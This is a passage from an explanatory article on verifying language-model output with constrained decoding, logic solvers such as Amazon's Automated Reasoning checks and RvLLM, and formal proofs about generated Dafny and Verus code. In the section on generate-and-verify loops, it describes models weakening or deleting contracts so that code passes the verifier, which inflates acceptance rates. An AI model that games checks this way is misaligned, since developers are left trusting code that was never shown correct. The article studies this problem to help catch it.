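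The algorithm can learn very slowly on longer outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes this to the number of different errors the algorithm has to encounter, which can grow exponentially with output length. In such cases, the algorithm performs much like discarding invalid outputs and retrying.

Matching the model's own distribution doesn't always produce better answers either. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral 7B. On one program-writing problem, 1,588 of the ASAp samples were correct, against 12 with ordinary masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 of its samples were correct, against 363 with ordinary masking. They found that ASAp had no strong effect on which problems the model could solve at all.

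Newer methods do this work before deployment. Özgü and colleagues generated 1,000 unconstrained texts with the model for each grammar, recording the parser state, lexer state and token at every step and whether the text ended up valid. They then trained a small model on these records to estimate c. Averaged over their grammars, the corrected output was four to five times closer to the target distribution than masked output, by a standard measure of divergence. Generation with the correction took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the output is still guaranteed to have a valid form.

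*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself by training it on outputs generated under the grammar. The training doesn't require known correct answers. It rewards outputs to which the original model assigns high probability given the input, and from which that model could reconstruct the input. On three tasks, this beat ordinary masking by 9.8 points on average, with no extra computation per output.

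### Do constraints harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models solve fewer problems when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. Later researchers often attributed the drop to the mask that blocks invalid tokens. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether the prompt's instruction to use the format could also be a cause.

They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, gave some of the models writing tasks too, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six open-weight models, they compared free-text answers with answers to a prompt that requested the format, and then added the mask to the same prompt. The prompt lowered accuracy by about 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by about another 1.6. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in 39 combinations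 of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the change was already present without the mask.

One likely reason is that the format cuts the reasoning short. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. When the model first answered freely and then converted its answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2, though the second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

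Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no points when the prompt asked for a format, and they mostly gained points on the logic puzzles. So the loss isn't inherent in structured output. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when a mask enforced XML. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation, perhaps because its structured-output training had focused on JSON. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and the open ones have at most 32 billion parameters.

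Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer that the constraint allows. Let y be the correct answer, a sequence of n tokens. Without a mask, the model produces it with probability P(y), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each of these by the value of Z at that step, so

P_mask(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

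Each Z is a total probability, so it is at most 1, and dividing by the Z values can't make P(y) smaller. The chance of a correct answer rises if the mask removes any token with positive probability while the model is generating y.

The proof requires both runs to have the same prompt and the same reasoning before the answer. The constraint must allow the correct answer, which it doesn't if the shop's schema offers only "refund" and "refuse" when the agent should ask a colleague. At each step, at least one allowed token must have a positive probability. A correct answer in the wrong format must also count as an error.

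The two-letter example fits the theorem. Suppose BB is the correct answer. For BB, Z is 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, so masking raises its chance from 9% to 0.09 / 0.9 = 10%. But masking also raises the chance of AA from 0.9% to 90%. Without the mask, most outputs are invalid, and a parser would catch them. If the shop discarded these and retried until it got a valid output, 91% of the records it kept would be correct, against 10% with the mask. The theorem compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, and masking can still do far worse than retrying without the mask.

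The 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues attribute to the mask do not contradict the proof either. In their single-pass tests, the reasoning was part of the formatted output, so the mask applied to it too and could change it. They also searched for answers in outputs that did not parse, and such outputs would count as errors in the proof.

When Nguyen and colleagues held the prompt and output format fixed in their own experiments, masking consistently maintained or improved accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B went from 60.7% to 66.1% on a task that involves giving the last letters of several words, with the same reasoning used in both versions. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that included facts about the answer, such as its exact number of letters. Constraining the reasoning was less reliable. Making the model begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one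 model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that answering inside a format such as JSON can reduce accuracy, and both attribute most of the loss to the prompt. Their results support letting the model reason freely and masking invalid tokens only in the final answer.

### Valid records with wrong answers

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured what masking does to models small enough to run on a user's own device. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. One condition used a prompt requesting JSON, and the other used a mask to enforce a schema with a single answer field.

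| | Prompt only | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid under the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

If a malformed answer counts as a failure, the mask lowered accuracy by only one point, because many of the correct answers without the mask were in broken JSON. The mask had a larger effect on the errors, since nearly nine in ten outputs with it passed the format check but were wrong. These figures are averages across the models, and one model, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask.

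Ray's second test is closer to what an agent does. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool. All outputs were valid with or without the mask, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting led to a 180-minute booking.

Masking alone can hardly explain a drop this large. All 200 unmasked outputs were valid, so an exact mask would have had almost nothing to remove, and by the theorem accuracy should have stayed at about 91.5% or higher. Something else probably differed between the conditions. The prompts may have differed, or the decoder may have accepted only one way of spacing the JSON where the validator accepts several. Ray treats the result as a property of the whole serving system rather than of the model, and SmolLM2's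 accuracy did change when it ran on different serving software. Developers therefore need to measure correct calls on the system they will deploy, with and without the mask.

The calendar schema accepted any duration of at least one minute, and a tighter schema would exclude some errors. The shop could generate a new schema for each order that caps the refund at the customer's payment. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that such limits can improve accuracy, but the limits can also hide mistakes. Suppose a customer paid 45 euros, and the model misreads the order and starts to write 120, one digit at a time. The mask allows 1 and then 12, but not the final 0, so the record grants a refund of 12 euros. If the mask had enforced only the format, the record would have contained 120, and comparing it with the order would have revealed the error.

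## Can a logic solver check free text against written rules?

A logic solver can check free text against written rules, but only after software has translated both into logic. The solver's reasoning is exact, so most errors come from the translation. Language models usually do this translation, which researchers call autoformalization.

### From a policy to a verdict

Suppose the shop's policy reads: "We refund orders within 30 days of delivery. We refund faulty goods at any time." A language model first turns this document into typed variables and rules, which the shop can reuse for every answer. Three variables are enough here: *days*, a whole number that counts the days since delivery, and *faulty* and *refundable*, each of which is true or false. The rules are:

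- days ≥ 0
- refundable ↔ (days ≤ 30 ∨ faulty)

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". Using it is already an interpretation, since the policy never states that nothing else qualifies for a refund.

When the agent writes an answer, a model translates it into premises (the facts the answer assumes about the case) and a claim. For "your kettle broke and it is day 40, so we can refund it", the premises are days = 40 and faulty, and the claim is refundable.

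An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, strings and similar data can be true together, then tests whether the claim follows from the rules and premises. It looks for a counterexample, a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. Here, a counterexample would require the order not to be refundable. Under the rules, such an order must be past day 30 and not faulty, but according to the premises, this kettle is faulty. There is no counterexample, so the claim follows. The solver also tests whether the opposite claim follows and whether the premises are consistent with the rules. These tests give four possible verdicts, listed here under Amazon's names.

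| Answer | Premises | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your kettle broke and it is day 40, so we can refund it." | days = 40, faulty | refundable | valid: the claim must be true |
| "Your kettle broke, but it is day 40, so we can't refund it." | days = 40, faulty | not refundable | invalid: the claim must be false |
| "It is day 40, so we can't refund it." | days = 40 | not refundable | satisfiable: the claim may be true or false |
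| "Your kettle arrives in 5 days, so we can refund it." | days = −5 | refundable | impossible: the premises break a rule |

The third answer is right if the kettle works and wrong if it is faulty, and the solver can return both cases as an explanation. Before testing the claim, the solver has to check that the premises can all be true together, because any claim can be proved from contradictory premises. With days = −5, it could prove both that the order is refundable and that it isn't.

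All these verdicts depend on the rules. If the model had omitted the exception for faulty goods and written refundable ↔ days ≤ 30, the solver would find the first answer invalid and the second valid, and both proofs would be correct.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to all its customers since August 2025. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the design, and An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in a later version of that paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

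To build the rules, the service splits a policy document into passages and has a model write variables and rules for each. It then merges variables whose descriptions are similar. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, too many for most people to review carefully.

The service therefore helps the policy's owner find mistakes. It flags contradictory rules and unused variables, and it uses fixed templates to display each rule in structured English, so no model can misdescribe a rule at this step. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a report also links every rule to the statements it came from. The owner can run two kinds of test. In one, the solver generates scenarios from the rules, and the owner judges whether each should be possible. Because no answer is translated, any mistake must lie in the rules. The other uses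 plain-English questions and answers, so it also tests the translation.

An airline's refund policy shows the kind of mistake a model can make. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model turned both passages into unconditional rules. When an answer promised a refund to a passenger who had been refused boarding, the two rules contradicted each other, and the resulting verdict of "impossible" led the reviewer to the problem. If the model had left out the exception altogether, the rules would still have been wrong, but there would have been no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

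When the service checks an answer, three language models translate it separately, and the solver tests whether their translations agree in meaning. If the agent writes, "The kettle broke on day 10 and you contacted us on day 40," one model might set *days* to 10 and the others to 40. By default, the service reports an ambiguous translation unless all three agree. It also gives no verdict on text that the policy's variables can't express, such as "our kettles are the best in town". The service only reports its findings, so the shop's software has to decide what to do with the answer. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

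An and colleagues give an example in which the solver's exactness lets it catch an error that two language models miss. A senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says that she can't afford it. Her ordinary price is $35.75 with tax. But the park also sells discounted credits, and using some of them lowers the total to $35.34, even though it shrinks her senior discount. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it.

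### What "up to 99%" measures

The launch notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". It does not define accuracy. The closest published figure is a quantity that An and colleagues call soundness:

1 − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all decisions)

This is a measured rate, not soundness in the logical sense. They checked 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and incorrect in 558. They also ran several language-model judges on the same answers.

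| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers confirmed | Share of acceptances that were right | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three judges, all agreeing | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking) | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 92.7% | 97.1% |

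The check with three translations failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. A program that rejected every answer would score 100% on soundness, so the 99.4% score means little without the share of correct answers that the check confirmed.

Amazon's check accepted 1.8% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 8.8% for the single judge. But the judge confirmed almost four times as many correct answers, and its acceptances were nearly as reliable. The reliability of a "valid" verdict also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the rates in the table carried over, about 99% of the Amazon check's acceptances would be right for an agent that errs 5% of the time, but only 89% for one that errs half the time.

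An and colleagues defend the low confirmation rate by arguing that the check is for regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay, and that an unconfirmed answer can be revised or sent to a person. That may suit a bank, but a shop would save little work if it had to send 85% of its correct answers for revision or review.

The main test used automatically written rules that nobody had corrected, which made it harder for the service. For the airline's policy, An and colleagues used 62 test answers to compare the rules before and after several hours of human correction. After correction, the service confirmed 45.5% of the correct answers, up from 25%, and accepted none of the wrong ones, down from two. However, only about a third of the test answers were new to the people making the corrections, and with 18 wrong answers in the set, zero acceptances is still compatible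 with a true wrong-acceptance rate of up to 15%. The main test was probably easy in another respect, because its wrong answers came from mechanical edits, such as deleting a condition, and real mistakes by language models may be harder to spot.

### Hand-written rules and whole conversations

A team doesn't need a machine to translate its policy into rules if an expert writes them. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (*RvLLM*, 2025) designed a simple rule language for this purpose and tried it on Singapore's rapid transit regulations. One rule is InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x), with a plain-English description of each term. A researcher needed three days to encode 31 of the 53 regulations.

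At runtime, a language model reads the text and marks each term as true, false or unknown for every person mentioned. The program then applies each rule whose conditions are all true, adds the conclusion to the known facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. It reports an inconsistency if a conclusion contradicts a known fact. In a story about Alex, who chews gum on a train, the rule implies that Alex isn't chewing gum, which contradicts the story.

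Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 304 short scenarios, nearly all of which contained a violation. They counted a violation as found if either the model or RvLLM flagged it. Adding RvLLM raised the share of violations found from 57.7% to 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and from 37.0% to 87.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding a second detector in this way can't lower the number of violations found, but it can add false alarms. Gemini's share of harmless scenarios correctly passed fell from 100% to 82.6%. That drop reflects four mistakes among only about two dozen harmless scenarios, so the test is weak evidence of how often RvLLM would disturb ordinary customers.

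RvLLM also can't confirm that an answer is right. It looks for contradictions, and it may find none just because the model missed a fact or nobody encoded the relevant rule. In a separate test on comparing numbers, RvLLM could not check any of the 100 answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, because it relied on the same model to extract the facts and the extraction failed every time.

Both systems check each text by itself, but some of the shop's rules concern the order of messages. For instance, the agent may promise a refund only after the customer has given an order number. TemporalGuard, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) credits to Cohen and colleagues, addresses such rules. *SoK* describes it as treating the conversation as a trace, turning each message into atomic propositions, and checking them against safety rules in past-time temporal logic. The shop's rule would be G(promise → once orderNumber), which a monitor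 could check with one stored bit.

It makes sense to have a monitor check the order of events, since language models do this poorly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that the models' accuracy on such questions dropped markedly as events moved further apart and as the number of constraints grew. But TemporalGuard still has the grounding problem, because it needs some way to determine whether a message counts as a promise.

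### How accurate is the translation?

Older results on translation were poor. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the lowest score on the planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, at 24.8%. Yet 96.1% of its problem descriptions were syntactically valid, so a syntax check would have passed nearly all of them.

Newer systems do much better on some tasks. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models translate a requirement into temporal logic, then compares the candidates as state machines and sends the differences back to the models until they converge. It scored 96.4% and 100% on strictly filtered versions of two benchmarks. The filtering was part of a clean-up in which the researchers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. A company's returns policy may contain similar ambiguities, and the company can't simply discard those rules. When the researchers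 applied the system to driving law, the main obstacle was that the available propositions did not cover the law's concepts.

Vocabulary also explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026). First-order logic is the standard logic for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, including statements with "every" and "some". The survey separates choosing the variables from writing the formula. Current reasoning models are good at writing the formula when given the variables and a description of each. Choosing the variables is harder to assess because no existing study directly measures the quality of the choice, yet that choice limits what the formulas can express. If the shop's only variable for payment is "refund issued", no formula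 can state how much the customer received.

Brunello and colleagues also warn against judging a translation by whether the solver's final answer is right. Most studies do this, but wrong formulas can lead to right answers. For example, if the translated refund policy lacks the exception for faulty goods, every test with a working kettle will still give the right answer.

An experiment at IBM suggests that a solver's accuracy depends heavily on how well the rules are translated into logic. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate several policies into logic once. Four other models then extracted the facts of each case, and a solver worked out the result. On airline baggage fees, three of the four models got between 94% and 100% of cases exactly right with the solver, while none exceeded 38% when given the policy as a prompt.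 On income tax, the solver again beat prompting, but accuracy was 31% with all four models. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors, so the fault probably lies in the translated tax rules they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps.

### Testing a translation without an answer key

A shop that translates its own policy has no correct formula to compare the result with. Round-trip checking looks for errors by translating back and forth. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do it as follows:

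1. A model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. In a third call, it translates this new English text into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

They applied the method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first attempt, the two formulas agreed for between 44.7% and 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After up to three rounds of targeted repair, agreement rose to between 79% and 95%. A disagreement doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong, since the back-translation may have introduced the error.

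Agreement doesn't prove that the formula is right either. Suppose that in step 1 the model drops the exception for faulty goods. The English text in step 2 then says that the shop refunds orders only within 30 days. Step 3 produces the same formula, and the solver correctly reports that the two formulas match. Amazon's use of three models has a similar weakness, because all three may misread a sentence in the same way.

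As a separate test, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. Across all repair methods, the model judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of those whose formulas did not. Agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence of a faithful translation. The 16% isn't an error rate, because the small model makes mistakes on legal text.

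Some rules failed under every repair method with at least one of the models. Many of these rules had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depend on another variable, all of which are common in returns policies. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using formulas in safety-critical systems without expert review, even when the formulas agree.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a solver instead of a language model to reach the verdict. Their program parses the English sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, and derives the logical formulas that the grammar allows. The solver then compares each of these with the language model's formula. For example, "some employee checks every return" can mean that one employee checks them all or that each return has somebody who checks it. FOL-Proof certifies a formula if it is equivalent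 to either reading.

The program rejects a formula only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches. It abstains if the grammar can't parse the sentence, if the sentence contains an unsupported construction, or if the search or the solver runs out of time. Malformed formulas get a separate verdict.

FOL-Proof was tested on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula, and judged every pair correctly. Half of the formulas contained one deliberate error. The best language-model judge got 74.4% right, but all the judges had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and a current large model might do much better. Clark and Katz then let a solver answer questions from three reasoning benchmarks only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. The solver's answers were all correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions on the three benchmarks.

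FOL-Proof wrongly certified a few formulas that translated "some A is not B" as "no A is B", a reading that the grammar allows but speakers rarely intend. For example, it could accept "no sale items are refundable" as a translation of a shop's rule that "some sale items are not refundable". The certificate therefore guarantees that the formula matches a possible reading of the sentence, which may not be the one the shop intended.

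FOL-Proof is also not yet ready to handle real policies. The benchmarks are mostly simple, artificial English, and FOL-Proof doesn't support arithmetic, so it would have to treat "within 30 days" as a single property with no number in it. Each new subject area also needs its own set of interpretation rules, which Clark and Katz wrote with a language model's help, tested, and then kept unchanged.

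### Vague words and missing facts

Even a perfect translation into logic can't make a vague rule precise. Suppose the shop refunds faulty goods only if the customer reports the fault "within a reasonable time" and "in good faith". The translation can include a true-or-false variable for each phrase, but a language model then has to decide whether 50 days was reasonable. The solver only makes the trivial inference that the goods are refundable if both variables are true.

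Nair and colleagues' results fit this. One of their policies was a set of workplace conduct rules, which require judgement rather than calculation. On these rules, the models classified 93% to 97% of cases correctly with a solver and 95% to 96% with a plain prompt. The shop could replace "reasonable" with a 60-day limit, which a solver can check, but that would change the policy. Alternatively, the check could stop at such words and pass the case to a person.

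People notice other gaps only when they try to formalize the text. The airline's policy offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify, which only the airline can settle.

Facts can be missing from the case as well as from the policy. If a customer on day 40 never mentions whether her kettle works, Amazon's check returns "satisfiable", and RvLLM marks the fact as unknown and draws no conclusion from it. Nair and colleagues use a logic that can fill gaps with default assumptions. With the default "not faulty unless stated", their solver would refuse the refund. This lets the service decide without more information, but the customer may lose a refund she is owed because nobody asked whether the kettle works.

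A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. In an AWS example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The check may accept the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. More generally, the solver does not check whether its premises are true. If a customer falsely says that her kettle arrived yesterday and the agent accepts the date, the promise of a refund follows validly from a false premise. The shop should therefore take delivery dates from its order records, as it would when checking the refund call itself.

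Finally, an answer can follow from true premises and still mislead, as Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. Suppose the agent tells a customer on day 10, "If you still have the box, we can refund your order." The shop doesn't require the box, so the sentence is true and the solver accepts it. But a customer who has thrown the box away will conclude that she can't get a refund. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model review the claims a solver approves, because these models tend to draw the same unstated conclusions as people.

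## What does a proof about generated code establish?

A proof about generated code shows that the code meets its formal contract on every input the contract allows. Suppose the shop's agent has written a script that adds up a customer's payments. Tests check the script on a few orders, while a proof covers every order the contract allows. The proof doesn't show that the contract describes the intended behavior, and a model that writes both the code and the contract can get either one wrong.

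### Three contracts for one method

A contract has two parts. The precondition states which inputs the code must handle, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks them with `requires` and `ensures`. This Dafny method returns the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
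  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= result
{
  result := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= result
  {
    if nums[i] > result { result := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `invariant` lines are hints for the proof. The verifier can't try every list, so it uses induction. It checks that the invariants are true before the loop starts and that each pass keeps them true. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so the last invariant covers every element and implies the second postcondition. Dafny turns each step into a formula, called a proof obligation, and an SMT solver looks for a counterexample.

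*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task to show how a verifier can accept a useless method. The table compares the method above with one that ignores the list and always returns 0.

| Postcondition | Correct method | Method that always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| result is in the list, and no element is larger | accepted | rejected |
| none | accepted | accepted |
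| result ≥ 0 | rejected | accepted |

Without a postcondition, the verifier only has to show things such as that the method finishes and never reads outside the list. With the postcondition "result ≥ 0", a method meant to return the largest element could return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still meet its contract. That contract is also too strict, because the verifier would reject a correct method, which returns −3 for [−5, −3].

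### The generate-and-verify loop

A language model can write the code, the contract and the hints together. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes all three from a description of the task.
2. The verifier generates the proof obligations and tries to prove them.
3. If a proof fails, the verifier reports where, for example that a pass through the loop may break an invariant.
4. The model revises its work, and the loop repeats until the verifier accepts the program or the attempts run out.

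Verus verifies Rust programs much as Dafny verifies programs written in its own language. In Lean and Rocq, the model usually has to write more of the proof itself, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. With either kind of tool, the model can guess freely, because if a guess is wrong, it only has to try again.

The verifier will also reject some correct programs, as expected from Rice's theorem. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) gives three versions of a function that finds the first position of a value in a list. The first is ordinary C that moves a pointer through memory and returns as soon as it finds the value, and the verifier ran out of time on it. The second used an index and failed because one invariant was missing. The third kept the current position and the answer so far in named variables that could be used in the invariants, and the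 verifier proved all 24 of its obligations.

Wang and Sun's system, VeriGen-C, prompts the model to write code in a provable style. After a failure, it repairs either the contract and hints alone or the code as well. Compared with a single attempt, this approach raised the share of tasks with a verified and relevant result from 5.5% to 44.5% on one benchmark, from 44.3% to 80.0% on a second and from 6.5% to 58.7% on a third.

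The word "relevant" matters because the easiest way to complete a difficult proof is to weaken the contract. A model that can't prove "no element is larger" can delete that line from the contract. VeriGen-C compares each verified contract with the original request and rejects those with no real content left. A language model does part of this comparison, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the proof.

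### What a 99% acceptance rate can mean

Vempaty and colleagues measured how misleading an acceptance rate can be. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 pipeline by Li and colleagues, in which a model solves a programming task in Dafny and a compiler translates the verified program into Python. They drew ten samples for each task in three sets of short programming problems. They checked whether any postcondition named a predicate or function from the program's separate specification file, a test that takes less than 10 milliseconds.

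| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted samples with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier had proved useful properties of these programs, such as that their loops end, but not that they compute the right answer. Of the 1,640 HumanEval samples, 1,270 passed an extended set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed a test.

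Vempaty and colleagues caution that a contract that doesn't refer to the specification isn't necessarily empty. "The result equals 2 × x" fully specifies a doubling function, yet it fails their check because it refers to no outside predicate. This problem affects only the few programs that had a postcondition the check rejected, 3.4% of those accepted on HumanEval. Their second caveat is that a predicate that is always true passes the check.

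The second and more important caveat is that Li and colleagues' prompt never asked for postconditions. Its worked example is a method without one, followed by expected results in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes that these statements are true while it verifies the program and checks them only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 copied this pattern, so the experiment is no evidence that it can't write contracts. The experiment does show that a 99% acceptance rate is nearly useless as a measure of the samples' correctness unless one also knows what the verifier had to prove about them.

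Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition isn't tied to the specification. They applied it to two sets of Rust problems and then ran the fully verified programs against hidden tests.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode part) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

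Vempaty and colleagues don't attribute every failure to a contract that misses part of the task, though that is the most obvious explanation. The translation from Dafny to Rust could have introduced an error, or the hidden test could be wrong. The table also shows that running only proved code would mean discarding many attempts, since the pipeline fully verified about half of them on the first set and 22% on the second.

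A program can be verified and pass hidden tests but still have an inadequate contract. VeriContest checked the contracts of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed its hidden tests, partly with Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. For example, given the list [5, 3, 7] and the wrong answer 0, the postcondition "result ≥ 0" returns true, which shows that it is too weak. Only 535 of the programs (41%) passed all the checks, which also required the precondition to match a reference.

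### Testing the contract

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares several such tests to find what each one misses. Below, P and Q are the precondition and postcondition of a generated contract, and P₀ and Q₀ are those of a reference contract that is supposed to be right.

The first test looks for empty contracts and needs no reference. The verifier tries to prove that P is always false, so the contract covers no input, or that Q is always true, so it rules out no output. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from another benchmark in which the premise is always false. A model that had to formalize the wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step becomes provable.

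The second test compares the contract with the reference through four implications:

- P₀ ⇒ P: the contract covers every input that the reference covers.
- Q ⇒ Q₀: every output the contract allows is one the reference allows.
- P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q: the same two relations in the other direction.

If the first two are true, the contract is at least as strong as the reference, and if all four are true, the contracts are equivalent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for {[1, 2], [3]} it allowed [9]. The contract isn't empty, and a correct function satisfies it, but Q ⇒ Q₀ is false.

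A failed implication is only a hint, because the solver may have been unable to prove a true statement, or the two postconditions may differ only on inputs that both preconditions exclude, such as the empty list in the maximum example.

The third test runs the contract on concrete inputs paired with both correct and incorrect outputs, much as Post2Exe does. Its results are definite but cover only the cases tried.

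Wang and colleagues applied the tests to 13,716 generated Verus programs for 762 tasks. Of the programs the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed all three tests. 23.6% failed the concrete cases, and the verifier could prove only 63.2% of those that passed the cases equivalent to the reference. Workflows and models with higher acceptance rates didn't consistently write more correct contracts, so a developer who picks a tool by its acceptance rate may get the loosest contracts.

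The references have errors too. Wang and colleagues screened theirs, selected 61 for review and found probable defects in 36. After they restored a guarantee missing from one reference, 10 of the 11 generated programs that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code in Lean, and judged the reference arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's makers had accepted.

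It is hard to say how well models write contracts. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, and the best wrote a contract that passed every test on 28% of HumanEval tasks. Passing required a model to prove in Rocq that the contract accepts each correct output, and the best model completed those proofs on only 30% of the tasks even when human experts had written the contracts. The score therefore seems to measure skill at proofs at least as much as skill at writing contracts. The results also cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

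A shop has no reference contract for a script that its agent wrote a minute ago. It can still run the test for emptiness and check the contract against a few dozen old orders, using their correct totals and some incorrect totals. If the contract accepts an incorrect total for any of these orders, it is too weak, whatever the verifier has proved from it.

### Proofs about compiled libraries

Another way to stop a model from weakening the contract is to take it from another source. Anthropic did this with the start-up Theorem in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are existing software, not model output, but generated scripts often call such libraries, and the method doesn't depend on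 who wrote the code.

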